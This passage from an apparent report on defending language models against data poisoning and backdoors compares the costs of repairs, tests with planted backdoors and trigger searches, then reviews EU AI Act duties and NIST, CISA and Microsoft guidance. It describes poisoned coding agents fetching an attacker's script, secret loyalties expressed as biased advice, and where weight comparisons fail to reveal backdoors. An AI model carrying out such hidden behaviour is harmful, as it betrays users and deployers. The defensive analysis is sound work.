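| One repair by fine-tuning | $5,000 | None | $5,000 |
| Tests of that repair with planted backdoors | $466,000 | None | $466,000 |
| New clean data and records | $160,000 | None | $160,000 |
| Search for single-token triggers | $300,000 | None | $300,000 |
| Vote on every request | None beyond normal training | 8 cents | $4,000,000 |
| Vote on risky commands only | $500,000 | 10 cents on one request in 50 | $600,000 |
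| Master password | $5,000 | 0.004 cents | $7,000 |
| Method secrecy | $40,000 | None | $40,000 |

Testing costs more than 90 times as much as the repair. The developer has to plant 20 backdoors, each in a separate copy of the model, then repair those copies and the unaltered model, and give another 21 copies plain fine-tuning for comparison. Every repair that changes the weights needs these tests, including the training that installs a master password. Testing with only five backdoors would cost about $126,000, but even if the repair removed all five, the upper limit on the share of such backdoors that survive would be about 45%, compared with 14% if it removed all 20. The developer could plant five different backdoors each month and combine the results, as long as the model and the repair don't change much in between.

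The search takes the 15 million runs calculated earlier. Extending it to two-token triggers would cost $45 billion, so nobody would run it even once, let alone monthly. More selective methods are affordable. According to AI News, Microsoft's backdoor scanner only runs the model and requires no training, so a developer could include it in every update.

Voting is the only measure whose cost depends mainly on traffic. If traffic grew tenfold, a vote on every request would add $40 million a month, while the search would still cost $300,000. Restricting the vote to risky commands saves most of this, although the company then has to train the five voters in addition to the main model. Smaller voters would reduce the cost further. At current traffic, using 250 silos instead of five would make a vote on every request add $249 million a month, which rules out the large certificates that Levine and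 Feizi obtained on images.

The prices don't reflect how well each measure works. The master password costs almost nothing but remains untested. On these assumptions, a developer worried about malicious commands might choose a monthly repair with full tests and a vote on risky commands. This would add about $1.07 million to a monthly bill of $1.5 million. Updating every three months would cut the repeated costs by two-thirds, but users would wait longer for improvements.

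### What EU law requires

The clearest legal duty to deal with data poisoning is in Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which applies to high-risk AI systems (European Commission, *Article 15*). Where appropriate, these systems must include measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks on their training data or on pre-trained components (model poisoning). They must also perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, so a single repair before release wouldn't be enough for a system whose updates bring in new data.

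Article 15 doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act and to 2 August 2028 for systems in products that EU safety law already regulates. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) lists employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement among the areas with sensitive uses, but not every system in those areas counts as high-risk, and an ordinary coding agent usually wouldn't. A system already on the market when the rules start to apply comes under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though those meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. It's unclear whether a monthly fine-tune is a significant design change, so a developer who updates often shouldn't rely on the exemption.

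The article sets no maximum attack success rate and names no repair. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte et al. find shortcomings in these provisions and call for closer alignment between the legal terms and machine-learning research. Technical standards should eventually fill in some of the detail, but delays in preparing them were one reason for the postponement. The general duty of resilience concerns "unauthorised third parties", which describes a hacker better than an employee with permission to edit the data. The sentence on poisoning has no such limit.

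The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models already apply, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control. Article 55 also requires them to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity, but it doesn't mention data poisoning by name. The AI Office can request access to a model, require changes to it, restrict its sale and impose fines. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

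Providers can voluntarily follow the code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, to show compliance with these duties. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to the most advanced models. The chapter's measures against insider threats include checking training data for signs of tampering, which supports the record-keeping of Plan A but doesn't cover what a developer should do when the checks find nothing. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most of the relevant providers have signed the code, and the AI Office prefers to hold technical discussions with providers before using its formal powers.

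### What official guidance and Microsoft recommend

None of the following guidance is legally binding. NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which also describes partitioned training, gives developers shared terms for poisoning attacks and surveys the defences. It suggests treating a poisoned generative model as an untrusted component and designing the application to limit the harm the model's outputs can do. This approach suits a developer who can't be sure a repair worked.

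The US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published *AI Data Security* in May 2025 with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends tracking where data came from, using hashes to check that they haven't changed, signing approved changes, and recording the data's history in a log that allows additions but no edits. These steps would produce records much like the tamper-proof ones that the clean-data repair requires. A company that buys a finished model can't take these steps itself, and according to the guidance, the model's developer should be able to give assurances about the training data.

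Microsoft published two posts on compromised agents in November 2026. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can cause coding agents to run an attacker's code. The other post, published two days earlier, concerns edited weights like those in Lazarus. Its main advice, as reported by Pogorelec, is to compare every checkpoint with its declared base model before deployment and after each update. This comparison can help reveal implanted neurons because they tend to show up as large changes to a few weight vectors, while ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights broadly.

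This comparison is a good way to protect a finished repair, but it probably wouldn't expose data poisoning, because poisoned training may change the weights as broadly as clean training does. If the base model itself contains the poison, the comparison can't reveal it, because the backdoor is in both versions.

Microsoft also recommends limiting the damage a surviving backdoor can do by giving agents only the permissions they need, running the code they write in an isolated environment, restricting outgoing network traffic, and requiring human approval for high-impact commands. These restrictions could have stopped the command-line agent from fetching the attacker's script, even if the backdoor remained in its weights. Davidson suggests counting it as a win for the defender if such controls prevent all harm, even when nobody detects the poison. The controls work less well against a secret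 loyalty expressed through biased advice, because giving advice requires no special permission.

### When the developer and the deployer are different companies

An employer might buy a tool for ranking job applicants from a vendor that built it on another company's language model. If the tool is high-risk, the vendor is its "provider" under the AI Act and must comply with Article 15. The model's developer has the separate duties for general-purpose models, including giving the vendor technical documentation. The employer, as the deployer, must follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the tool, monitor how it works and report serious problems. If the employer substantially modifies the tool, the employer can become the provider and take on the duties of Article 15.

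The vendor depends on the developer for most of the technical conditions. It can't inspect the pretraining data or verify how the developer repaired the model. Article 25 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on what information and technical access the suppliers will give. The 2026 regulation added fines for breaching that duty. The requirement takes effect at the same time as Article 15. Until then, the vendor could ask for similar terms in its contract: notice of every change to the weights, the test results after each repair, and prompt warning if the developer suspects poisoning. Companies that build on general-purpose models can already report a developer to the AI Office for alleged breaches.

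Some repairs depend on technical conditions that the deployer has no legal duty to meet. A deployer who writes its own system prompt has to keep the master password in it. If the deployer fine-tunes the model, the developer's repair is no longer the last change, so the deployer has to repeat the tests or pay the developer to do so. Few deployers could run these tests themselves, because they involve planting 20 backdoors and measuring what survives. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can keep control of the weights and apply each new repair for every customer at once. If it lets customers download the weights, it can publish a repaired version but can't make anyone install it.
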